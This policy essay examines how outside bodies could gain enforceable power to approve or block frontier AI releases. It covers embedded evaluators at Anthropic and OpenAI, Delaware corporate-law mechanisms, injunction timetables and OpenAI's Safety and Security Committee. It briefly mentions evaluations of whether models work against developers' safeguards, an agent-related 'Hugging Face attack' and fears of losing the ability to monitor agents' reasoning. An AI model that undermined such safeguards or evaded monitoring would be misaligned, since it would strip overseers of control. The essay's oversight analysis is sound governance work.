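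METR could publish a warning before a release, but none of the reported terms lets it stop or delay Anthropic's decision. Press accounts also leave out how long the arrangement lasts and who may end it, so METR's independence may depend on Anthropic's willingness to continue the arrangement.

METR's team of six may also be too small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, whose members rotate. Krell expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while trying to design its own tests.

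### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised in September that OpenAI's outside evaluators would have "employee-like access", but the agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. The table draws on the terms collected in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR will examine reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results.

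| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models work against OpenAI's safeguards; six people for four months | Agreed models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run, within agreed limits; METR sets its own priorities | Not reported in detail |
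| Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", without a public definition | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms show how much an outside assessor's independence depends on the details of its agreement. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI chooses them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but not just because it is unfavourable. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance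 with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot.

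Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry did not yet have standards for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

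Apollo still has more freedom to publish than OpenAI used to give evaluators. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that evaluators needed approval to publish results from pre-release testing. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve a post by METR (2026) about GPT-5.6 Sol.

An approver would need to know whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and thezvi points out that none of the four assessments covers this. None of the reported terms allows an assessor to delay a decision, either. Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work "may not amount to much" if developers gave the findings little weight in their decisions.

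### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI's control over which staff may talk to assessors is more troubling because the company had recently dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute about outside contacts. On 1 October, OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken company policies, including in work that involved an outside evaluator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

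Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for several months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

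Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any. Wang wrote that anyone still at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging the company to keep working with outside evaluators.

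OpenAI answered the next day in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also agreed with the researchers that developers should preserve their ability to monitor frontier models, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

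The statement did not describe the breach, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three leaked secrets or did the work OpenAI had given them. Either way, employees who do not know which conversations are safe will probably have fewer of them, so an approver would learn less. An approver's contract could list what staff may tell it without permission, and have somebody outside management review any dismissal connected with those conversations. More than 200 researchers have also asked for protection from retaliation by signing the evaluators' open letter.

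### A supervisor with authority to stop work

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to turn the embedded evaluator into a supervisor. An independent team inside each developer would have an employee's access, as METR does at Anthropic, but all participating developers would fund it through a shared pool. The team could also stop three kinds of step, which the developer would have to make public beforehand: training runs above a set amount of computing, releases of models above a set level of ability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox.

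The team would first take a concern to a named senior person at the developer, then to the board, and finally to an independent body that also managed the pool. Each step would have a time limit. The person with authority to stop work would not report to the chief executive, and the developer could not dismiss them. In an emergency, that person could impose a short stop, which only the independent body could extend. The developer would have a right to a fast appeal.

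The supervisor would also have to record its decisions not to act. The reason is the 2023 collapse of Credit Suisse. The Swiss regulator had raised concerns about the bank for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest one.

As described, the proposal gives the supervisor a veto, so a dangerous step could go ahead if an overworked supervisor failed to react. Another part of the proposal would help. Each developer would publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it, and would commit in advance to the tests and incident reviews it must finish before the next step. If the supervisor had to certify this work as complete before the step could begin, the veto would become an approval requirement.

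The proposed independent body does not yet exist, and Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract, restructure or move the work abroad. To avoid penalising the first company to join, they would activate the stops on training and release only after a set number of laboratories had signed. This reduces the disadvantage of joining early, but every developer could still wait for the others to sign. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

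### Are evaluators ready to block a release?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the supply of outside assessors for frontier models "relatively nascent" and says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure work. Its members include the developers who would need outside approval.

Evaluators also acknowledge limits in their methods. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities on software tasks depended heavily on how it scored the results. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, said they lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents were doing together. The researchers relied on other AI agents for much of the analysis, and Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt complaining that the output was often wrong or overconfident. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement, says that METR had not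 meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

An approver with these tools would sometimes block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. But the developer relies on similarly uncertain tests and also has a financial interest in the answer. According to its list of *Scheming research*, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released anyway on 5 February 2026. If Anthropic had needed Apollo's consent, the release would have waited. The delay would have been unnecessary if the model was safe, and Apollo would have needed to know what further evidence could change its answer.

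The first approval gates should depend on things that evaluators can check fairly well, such as whether a developer finished the tests it promised, whether its monitoring covers internal use and whether it fixed the cause of an earlier incident. The gates should not require a general finding that a model is safe, because current methods cannot support one.

The other serious objection is that developers would shut out evaluators who could block a deployment, or choose compliant ones. METR's reports provide some evidence for this. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. This affected which redactions it disputed, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim. METR and Redwood said that fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents also influenced how they drafted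 and redacted their Hugging Face report. These evaluators could only publish their findings, and a developer would have more reason to exclude one who could stop a launch worth billions of dollars.

There is a strong argument against giving blocking power to an evaluator whose access the developer can withdraw. The argument is weaker when the contract guarantees access and the developer can't deploy without the evaluator's consent, because withholding records would then delay the developer's own product. The developer might still influence the evaluator over time, or end up doing the checking itself. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, the regulator had let Boeing check its own aircraft.

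Separating the evaluator from the approver would help. METR or Apollo could collect and publish the evidence, while a trust with fixed-term members decided whether to approve deployment. A developer would gain less by excluding a critical evaluator if the trust could appoint another, and evaluators would not have to issue a verdict that their methods cannot yet support. The trustees would need enough technical knowledge to question what they were told, and enough money to hire a second evaluator when the first one's findings were in dispute.

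## Giving the approver a right that a court will enforce

Even a trust with independent members and good advisers cannot stop a developer that ignores its refusal unless it has a legal right that management cannot cancel alone and standing, which is the entitlement to bring a claim in court. OpenAI and Anthropic formed their corporations in Delaware, where a company can write an approval right into its charter, attach it to a special class of shares or promise it in a contract. If a trust holds the right, the trustees must use it for a stated purpose.

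A published safety policy usually gives the approver no right that a court will enforce. Courts enforce a contract when each side gave something (called consideration) in return for the other's promise, and a member of the public who reads a policy has given nothing. The synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024) cites a possible exception, a 2005 case in which a court thought that a board's policy might be enforceable if shareholders had relied on it when they voted to move their company to Delaware.

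### The board's power to manage the company

Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law puts a company's business under the direction of its board, except where that law or the company's charter provides otherwise. Unless an outside approval requirement fits one of these exceptions, a shareholder could ask a court to strike it down.

Many lawful contracts also restrict a board. A ten-year lease, for example, limits what a company's future directors can do, and courts treat it as ordinary business. Courts are stricter about agreements that settle who governs the company. *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026), a judgment of Delaware's Court of Chancery, describes the traditional test, under which a court asks whether an agreement removes "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own best judgment on management matters. Requiring outside approval for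 every frontier release could fail that test, because deciding when to release models is a large part of running an AI company.

A charter provision avoids most of this difficulty. Section 141(a) allows the charter to give board powers to "such person or persons" as it names and does not require them to be directors or shareholders, so a safety council would qualify.

The same sentence of section 141(a) also covers the board's duties. A court might decide that a council exercising a board power owes the shareholders the same fiduciary duty as a director, which would make it harder for the council to refuse a profitable release. To reduce that risk, the charter should give the council only the right to withhold consent and should list the factors the council must consider. The board would still decide whether to launch a model that the council had cleared.

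### Who can change each right, and who can sue on it

| Route | Who can change it | Who can sue on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter provision | The board and a majority of the voting shares, unless the charter also requires the approver's consent | Shareholders, and perhaps the approver it names | An approver without shares may be unable to stop an amendment or prove standing |
| Special share class | The same people, but the class votes separately on changes that would harm its rights | The holder of the class | The company may get round it through a merger or a subsidiary |
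| Contract | The parties to it | The parties, and any outsider they clearly entitle to enforce it | The parties can cancel it, and section 141(a) may apply |
| Trust | Whoever the trust deed names | Trustees can sue the company on the rights they hold | The deed binds the trustees and not the company |

A charter provision is public and lasts through changes of management, but founders and investors together often have enough votes to delete it. The provision should therefore require the approver's consent for any change to it.

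A special share class gives the approver a more secure position. A developer could issue a safety council a single share that carries no dividend and no vote in ordinary elections. Its only right would be to consent before certain releases. The Delaware Code allows such a right if the charter states it. The company should not be able to buy the share back, and the council should not be able to sell it.

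The share's terms must also cover ways of avoiding the consent right. A developer might merge into a new company whose charter has no such class of share, or move a model to a subsidiary and release it from there. The consent right should therefore apply to every company in the group and to any merger that would remove it.

A contract is quicker because the board can usually sign one without a shareholder vote. That makes it a reasonable first step for a developer that wants outside approval in place before its next release. But the parties can end or weaken the contract just as quickly if the approver gives in to pressure from management.

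A trust mainly governs how its trustees use the rights they hold. If they neglect the trust's purpose, a beneficiary, an enforcer named in the deed or, for a charitable trust, the state's attorney general may be able to sue them. The trustees can stop a release only if they also hold a right against the company. The strongest arrangement is probably a special share held by a trust, plus a contract that gives the trustees the information and money they need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to choose Anthropic directors also comes from special shares.

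### The Moelis case and section 122(18)

Delaware courts and legislators have recently argued over how far a contract can restrict a board. The dispute began with an agreement that Moelis & Company, an investment bank, signed the day before its shares began trading. The other parties were its founder, Ken Moelis, and three of his affiliates. The agreement required the board to get Moelis's written consent before taking eighteen kinds of action, which the Delaware Court of Chancery said covered "virtually everything the Board can do".

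A pension fund that held shares in the bank sued. In February 2024 the court held that the eighteen consent requirements violated section 141(a) and were void, meaning they had never had any legal effect. The bank had granted these rights in a contract, although it could have put such rights in its charter.

The Delaware legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18), which took effect on 1 August 2024. The section allows a company to contract with current or prospective shareholders to require the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies" before the company takes a specified action. Section 141(a) no longer prevents such contracts. The board must set a minimum for what the company receives in return, and the contract may not contain anything that would be unlawful in a charter.

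The new section also covered older contracts, but it excluded lawsuits already in progress, so the Moelis appeal continued under the old law. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision because the fund had sued too late. According to *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026), the court reasoned that the bank could lawfully have put the same rights in its charter, so the agreement was at worst voidable, meaning that it stayed in force until somebody successfully challenged it. The fund had waited nine years, six of them after the comparable time limit had expired. The court did not decide whether the rights violated section 141(a).

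A contract is now a fairly secure way for an approver that holds shares to get an enforceable right, though it has limits. According to the synopsis of the 2024 act, a company can opt out of section 122(18) in its charter, so the approver should read the charter before relying on a contract. The section allows remedies against the company but not against individual directors. Directors still owe fiduciary duties when they decide whether to perform or break the contract, and a court can refuse to enforce a contract if making or performing it breaches those duties.

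An outsider without shares gets less protection. According to the synopsis, companies can still make similar promises to non-shareholders under their general power to contract. That power does not override section 141(a), so a shareholder could argue that the gate takes too much power from the board. After the 2026 ruling, the gate would probably stay in force unless someone challenged it in time. A narrow gate over a few dangerous steps would be easier to defend than one covering eighteen categories, as in the Moelis agreement.

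The outsider could avoid the argument by buying a share before signing, if the contract says that the outsider is signing as a shareholder. Alternatively, an existing shareholder could sign a contract with the developer naming the outsider as the body whose consent the developer needs. Section 122(18) gives directors and shareholders as examples of such bodies but doesn't exclude others. This contract should state that the outsider can enforce it, since the shareholder might not want to sue.

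An approver that becomes a shareholder may take on new obligations, because Delaware courts can impose fiduciary duties on a shareholder who controls a company. In 2025 the legislature narrowed the definition of control. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2025) argue in *Contract Rights and Control* that these reforms overlooked the effect of section 122(18). A council that can veto the budget, hiring and every product would run a greater risk of being treated as a controller than one that can only refuse a few releases.

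The Goosehead case concerned similar rights over pay. Goosehead Insurance had agreed to get its founding owners' approval for many actions, including changes to the pay or share awards of five senior officers. A shareholder challenged the agreement, and the parties settled. Under the settlement, the owners kept their approval rights over pay and incentive plans but gave up those over hiring and dismissal.

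The settlement also let the board act without the owners' approval if it reasonably determined that its fiduciary duties required it. The board normally had to give the owners notice and a hearing first. As Laster points out, the owners could still ask a court whether the board had met that standard. A safety council might have to accept a similar exception in a contract, but the exception would weaken the approval requirement, because a developer losing customers to a rival could say that its duties required a launch. The contract should at least make the developer wait while a court considers that claim.

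### The golden share in U.S. Steel

The US government obtained an outside consent right in 2025 through a golden share in U.S. Steel, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought the company for nearly $15 billion. A golden share gives its holder control over certain decisions without majority ownership. Holland & Knight (2025) notes that Britain has one in the defence company BAE Systems and France has one in Thales, but that such shares are rare in the United States.

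The government's share lets it appoint and remove one independent director and block specified actions, such as reducing the capital that the companies had committed to invest. S&P Global quotes a commentator who expected the share to carry no equity. A safety council could likewise hold a right over a company's decisions without gaining when the company's value rises.

U.S. Steel's charter is unusually precise about who the approver is. While Trump is president, the listed actions require "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" (Spotlight PA, 2025). At any other time, the Treasury and Commerce Departments must consent. Because the charter requires written consent, the company cannot treat silence as permission. In a November 2025 letter, Trump named a designee for the consent powers and appointed the government's director (*Letter From the President to United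 States Steel Corporation*, 2025).

An AI developer's charter could copy the written-consent rule and the arrangement for a successor. It should name an office rather than an individual, so that the right does not depend on one person's views or popularity. The government also has a contract with the two companies, a National Security Agreement, in addition to its share. But Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* notes that this agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check it for exceptions. An AI developer that wants credit for requiring outside approval should publish the full text of the arrangement.

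U.S. Steel and Nippon had a strong reason to agree, because the president can block foreign takeovers on national security grounds. A private safety council has no such leverage and would have to get its share from a developer that wanted investment, a licence or public trust.

### Who may bring a claim

A party to a contract can sue when the other side breaks it, and the holder of a special share can sue when the company violates the rights attached to that class of share. An approver should hold at least one of these rights to sue, so that it does not have to persuade somebody else to go to court.

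Other shareholders may be able to help enforce the consent requirement. Section 124 of the Delaware law lets a shareholder with any number of shares ask a court to stop a company from acting beyond its corporate power. A charter that says the company "has no power" to release a model without consent would give shareholders a better argument than one that merely tells the board to seek consent. The attorney general could also ask for an injunction against unauthorised business. But section 124 does not make an unauthorised act invalid, so the developer's contracts with customers might remain in force until a court intervened.

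Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public purpose. Under section 367 of the Delaware law, they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At the $2 trillion valuation in The Indian Express' headline about Anthropic, a 2% stake would cost $40 billion, so a stock-market listing would let far more people bring such a lawsuit.

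These shareholders could lose even if the developer had ignored a refusal. The court would ask whether the directors had balanced the competing interests properly, and directors who had studied the risks and had no personal conflict would have a good defence. In a lawsuit over an approval right, the court would consider the much simpler question of whether the approver had consented. The 2% threshold applies only to claims about balancing, so it should not prevent the holder of a special share from enforcing its own right.

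Attorneys general can act for the public when a charity misuses its assets or breaks its commitments. That matters at OpenAI, where a nonprofit holds rights over the company and has made promises to two states. But an attorney general chooses which cases to bring and may be unwilling to sue a large local employer. An approver can send evidence and ask the attorney general to act, but can't require it.

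Members of the public usually have no standing to enforce a developer's agreement to get outside approval before deploying a model. Someone injured by a model may be able to claim for that injury afterwards, but fear of a future release does not normally entitle a person to enforce a contract between other parties. The developer and its approver could give an outside group the right to enforce their agreement. They should name the group, because a promise made for the benefit of "humanity" leaves a judge unsure who may sue.

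### What Musk v. OpenAI left undecided

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have settled whether a donor can enforce a developer's founding promises. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He claimed that his co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning OpenAI into a for-profit business.

According to Michigan Public (2026), Musk wanted the court to remove both men from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to pay OpenAI's nonprofit foundation up to $150 billion. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his money, so he had no charitable trust to enforce.

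The court did not rule on that argument, or on whether OpenAI had broken its promises, because it found that Musk had sued too late. A jury in Oakland, California, reached that finding on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The final decision was hers because the jury's verdict was only advisory, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains.

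The parties disagreed about when the alleged breach happened. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk said that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that the dates were a disputed question of fact, so the judge had twice refused to end the case on this ground before trial.

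Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) still described the appeal as a promise. It did report an appeal under way in a separate case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

The case therefore provides no precedent for or against donors who want to enforce a developer's mission. It does show the danger of waiting when a company changes gradually. An approval gate makes the breach easier to date, because it occurs on the day the developer releases a model without written consent. The approver should still object in writing to every violation. If it lets three small releases pass, the developer may argue that the approver has given up the right to stop the fourth. The contract can say that silence after one breach does not excuse the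 next.

### Why an approver needs an injunction

An injunction is a court order to do or not do something. Damages are money awarded for a loss. A safety council loses little or no money when a developer releases a model that the council refused to approve, so a court might find a clear breach and award the council almost nothing in damages.

The contract could set a payment for a breach in advance, but a developer might prefer to breach and pay. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to roughly $190 million a day. A payment of $10 million a day would be small compared with what a popular new model could earn. A court might refuse to enforce a much larger payment on the ground that it punishes the breach instead of estimating the loss. The 2024 Delaware act lets merger agreements include such penalties, but it doesn't extend that permission to contracts under section 122(18).

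An injunction protects the approver's decision directly. To get one before trial, the approver must normally show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that this harm outweighs the harm the injunction would cause the developer. Anyone who knowingly defies the order can be punished for contempt of court. The contract should say that a release without consent causes irreparable harm. Delaware judges have often accepted such clauses, though they are not bound by them.

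Courts also normally require security from the side that obtains an early injunction, to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. A developer could say that each week of delay would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than a nonprofit could post as security. The parties should agree beforehand on a small amount of security and ask the court to accept it.

The developer may reasonably argue that customers need the new model to repair security flaws, or that a rival is about to release something similar. A judge who knows little about AI may hesitate to hold back a major product because a private council objects. The approver will have a better chance if it asks for a short-term order that covers one model and lets the developer keep its existing products running and make urgent repairs.

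### A release announced 72 hours ahead

Suppose a safety council refuses consent on a Monday. At nine on Tuesday morning, the developer announces that it will release the model anyway at nine on Friday. The council asks the Court of Chancery for a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order that keeps things as they are until a fuller hearing. The timetable below is demanding but possible if the court agrees to hear the case urgently.

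| Time after the announcement | What happens | What the parties must have drafted or arranged |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 hours | The council confirms its refusal and tells the developer to stop | A signed record of the refusal and an address for urgent notices |
| 3–6 hours | The council decides to sue | Power for the chair to act if members are away, a retained Delaware law firm and money for the case |
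| 6–20 hours | Lawyers file the claim and ask for an urgent hearing | A draft claim, proof of the council's right to sue and a clause choosing the court |
| 20–40 hours | The developer replies | Its consent to an urgent hearing and a named agent who can accept court papers |
| 40–55 hours | The judge hears both sides | Clear definitions of the model, the release and valid consent, with agreed terms on irreparable harm and security |
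| 55–65 hours | The judge rules, and the council delivers any order | Contact details for the executives and cloud providers who can stop the launch |
| 65–72 hours | The developer cancels the release and confirms this in writing | A duty to report compliance and preserve records |

The judge has little time to learn whether a model is dangerous, so the documents should not require the judge to decide that. If the release needs "written consent, which the council may withhold in its judgment", the judge can check for a signed document. If the council may not withhold consent "unreasonably", the developer can bring experts and test results to argue that the refusal was wrong. The council should have to act honestly and give reasons, but the parties can settle disputes about those reasons later, while the model stays unreleased.

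An ordinary commercial contract could delay a ruling for too long. Many contracts require the parties to negotiate for 30 days before suing, and others send every dispute to private arbitration. Section 122(18) permits arbitration, which may be useful if the arbitrators understand AI, but someone must be able to issue an order before Friday. The contract should let the council seek emergency relief in court while it waits for an arbitration panel.

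Three days is still too short to rely on. A better contract would require ten working days' notice before any gated step and forbid the developer from taking it while a request for an injunction is pending. The developer would then break the contract by announcing a release for Friday, even before the judge considered the refusal. Longer notice would also help if the announcement came on the evening before a public holiday.

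The developer might release the model without announcing it, or start using it internally without the council's knowledge, so the contract should require a senior officer to certify each month which models are in use and who has access to them. If the council discovers an unapproved release, it can ask the court to order the developer to withdraw access. Such an order works for a model on the developer's own servers but not for published weights, so the contract should require a longer notice period for publishing weights than for any other release.

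## What outsiders can block at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors from the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, can halt a model's release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of Anthropic's directors but has no comparable power over releases. Judging either body as an approver requires knowing what it can refuse, where it gets its information, who can overrule it and whether it has ever used its power.

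### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept some control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control over the business. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would pay for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan because they supervise charities in their states. After long negotiations, OpenAI left the nonprofit in charge of choosing the company's board and made 20 commitments. In October 2025 the attorneys general agreed not to object.

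The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a similar statement from Delaware set out OpenAI's commitments. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds Class N shares in the company, which give it the sole power to appoint directors and also let it remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of action, including changing its mission, selling material assets and creating new shares that can vote for directors. These approval rights protect the company's structure and do not cover releasing a model.

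Other shareholders can also remove directors, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains. They need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit owned 26% of the company at the time. If every share carried one vote and the nonprofit opposed a removal, the removal would need about nine-tenths of the other votes. Investors could probably reach that level only in a severe dispute, but a director who blocked profitable releases for years might cause one.

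### The committee's power over releases

The California memorandum requires the company and the nonprofit to sign a contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The memorandum also lets the committee require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model's test results fall within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

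A slow committee would delay a model's release if it had the approval right, but not if it only had the power to halt releases. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has spoken of a "final review" of models, which suggests that OpenAI waits for an answer. The contract should show whether it has to, but OpenAI had not published it by early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain.

The company's charter also requires the committee's members and the company's board to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they deal with safety and security. Unlike ordinary directors, they may not weigh shareholders' financial interests in these decisions. A director could still argue that revenue serves the mission by paying for safety research, but could not claim that they had to approve a risky release because investors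 would lose too much from a delay.

The nonprofit has its own financial reason to want growth. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern in 2025 that the warrant could bias the committee towards speed.

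Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, although he is not a board member. He receives everything that the company regularly shares with its directors, plus any further information they get about safety. This protects him from being told less than the board, but he and the board could both miss a problem if management doesn't report it or if a warning stays with an engineering team.

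A different commitment could fill that gap. The company must give the nonprofit the staff, research access and services it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. On paper, the nonprofit could demand a team of engineers to examine a model for the committee, and management could not refuse because of the cost.

### Kolter's testimony about two delays

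Kolter described the committee's work in court on 12 May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee asked for information or more data before its final review, and the wait for an answer delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

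A director said under oath that the committee had held up releases. Similar evidence exists for few outside bodies at frontier developers. Not For Private Gain, which is generally critical of OpenAI, rates the company as compliant with its commitment on halting releases because of this testimony.

But the testimony leaves out most of what one would need to judge the committee's strength. In the quoted passages, Kolter did not identify the models or explain the delays. It is also unclear whether either formal request came after the October 2025 agreement, since the committee predates it.

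If management agreed that a model needed another fortnight of testing, a delay that the committee "requested" shows cooperation more than power. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for a delay that management strongly opposed. It would be stronger evidence of power if the committee blocked a major launch over management's objections. OpenAI could make the record much more informative by publishing a short log of each request, the length of the delay and the outcome, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

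### Gaps in the committee's scope, independence and staffing

OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. The nonprofit's board gave the committee its original authority in a resolution passed on 15 September 2024, which covers "model development and deployment". That phrase could include a decision to resume dangerous tests after an incident, but the full resolution is not public. Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon and whether it had any part in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of that attack, which is a different task from approving the tests beforehand.

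The rules that OpenAI's staff use every day may not mention the committee's power. The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and as of early September 2026 it did not say that the committee could require safeguards or stop a deployment. A new version could list the decisions that staff must send to the committee and require them to wait for its answer before going ahead.

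The committee's independence is a harder problem. In September, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general required annual training for these directors on the different duties they owe in each role. Training may help a director who wants to keep the roles separate, but it does not change who sits on the nonprofit's board. In 2025 Not For Private Gain warned that the power to appoint and remove directors would be "effectively meaningless" if the people on both boards were loyal mainly to the company.

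The overlap between the two boards could also affect enforcement. The contract is between the company and the nonprofit, and the committee belongs to the nonprofit. If management ignored a refusal by the committee, the nonprofit's board would probably have to decide whether to sue, and nearly all of its members also direct the company they would be suing. The contract could avoid this by letting Kolter hire lawyers and go to court without a vote of the full board.

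OpenAI promised to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. It had not named one by early September. It had added two directors to the nonprofit's board in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but also put them on the company's board. Vélez and Vince run companies that OpenAI's website lists as customers, and Not For Private Gain sees a possible conflict of interest. A second nonprofit-only director would give Kolter an ally who also has no seat on the company's board, though most of the nonprofit's directors would still have one.

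Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time. The nonprofit had no chief executive and made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and the hires it announced were mainly in grantmaking and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". If the committee relies on the company's staff for its evidence, management may be able to shape a decision long before the committee votes.

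OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was also due around the anniversary of the restructuring. OpenAI had not published it by early September. The commitment requires only that the report show progress towards the mission, so a long account of charitable grants could satisfy it. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover when the committee used its power, what staff it has and how it learned about security incidents.

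### What the attorneys general can do

California's attorney general has no right under the memorandum to approve a model's release, and OpenAI does not have to give notice of a release. The attorney general's rights mostly concern changes to the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or an amendment that materially weakens the nonprofit's Class N rights. Moving either headquarters out of California also requires notice.

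The notice must contain all the facts the attorney general needs to evaluate the change, or it does not count as filed. The attorney general can then ask for more information and hire experts, whose reasonable costs the nonprofit must pay. The memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent to the change, so this is only a right to advance notice. Three weeks' notice would still allow time to prepare a lawsuit, and OpenAI has accepted the San Francisco Superior Court's authority over disputes about the memorandum.

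The nonprofit must also send the attorney general its contract with the company and warn of any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum sets no minimum notice period for such a change. A revised agreement should set one, because the committee affects releases more than the location of OpenAI's headquarters does.

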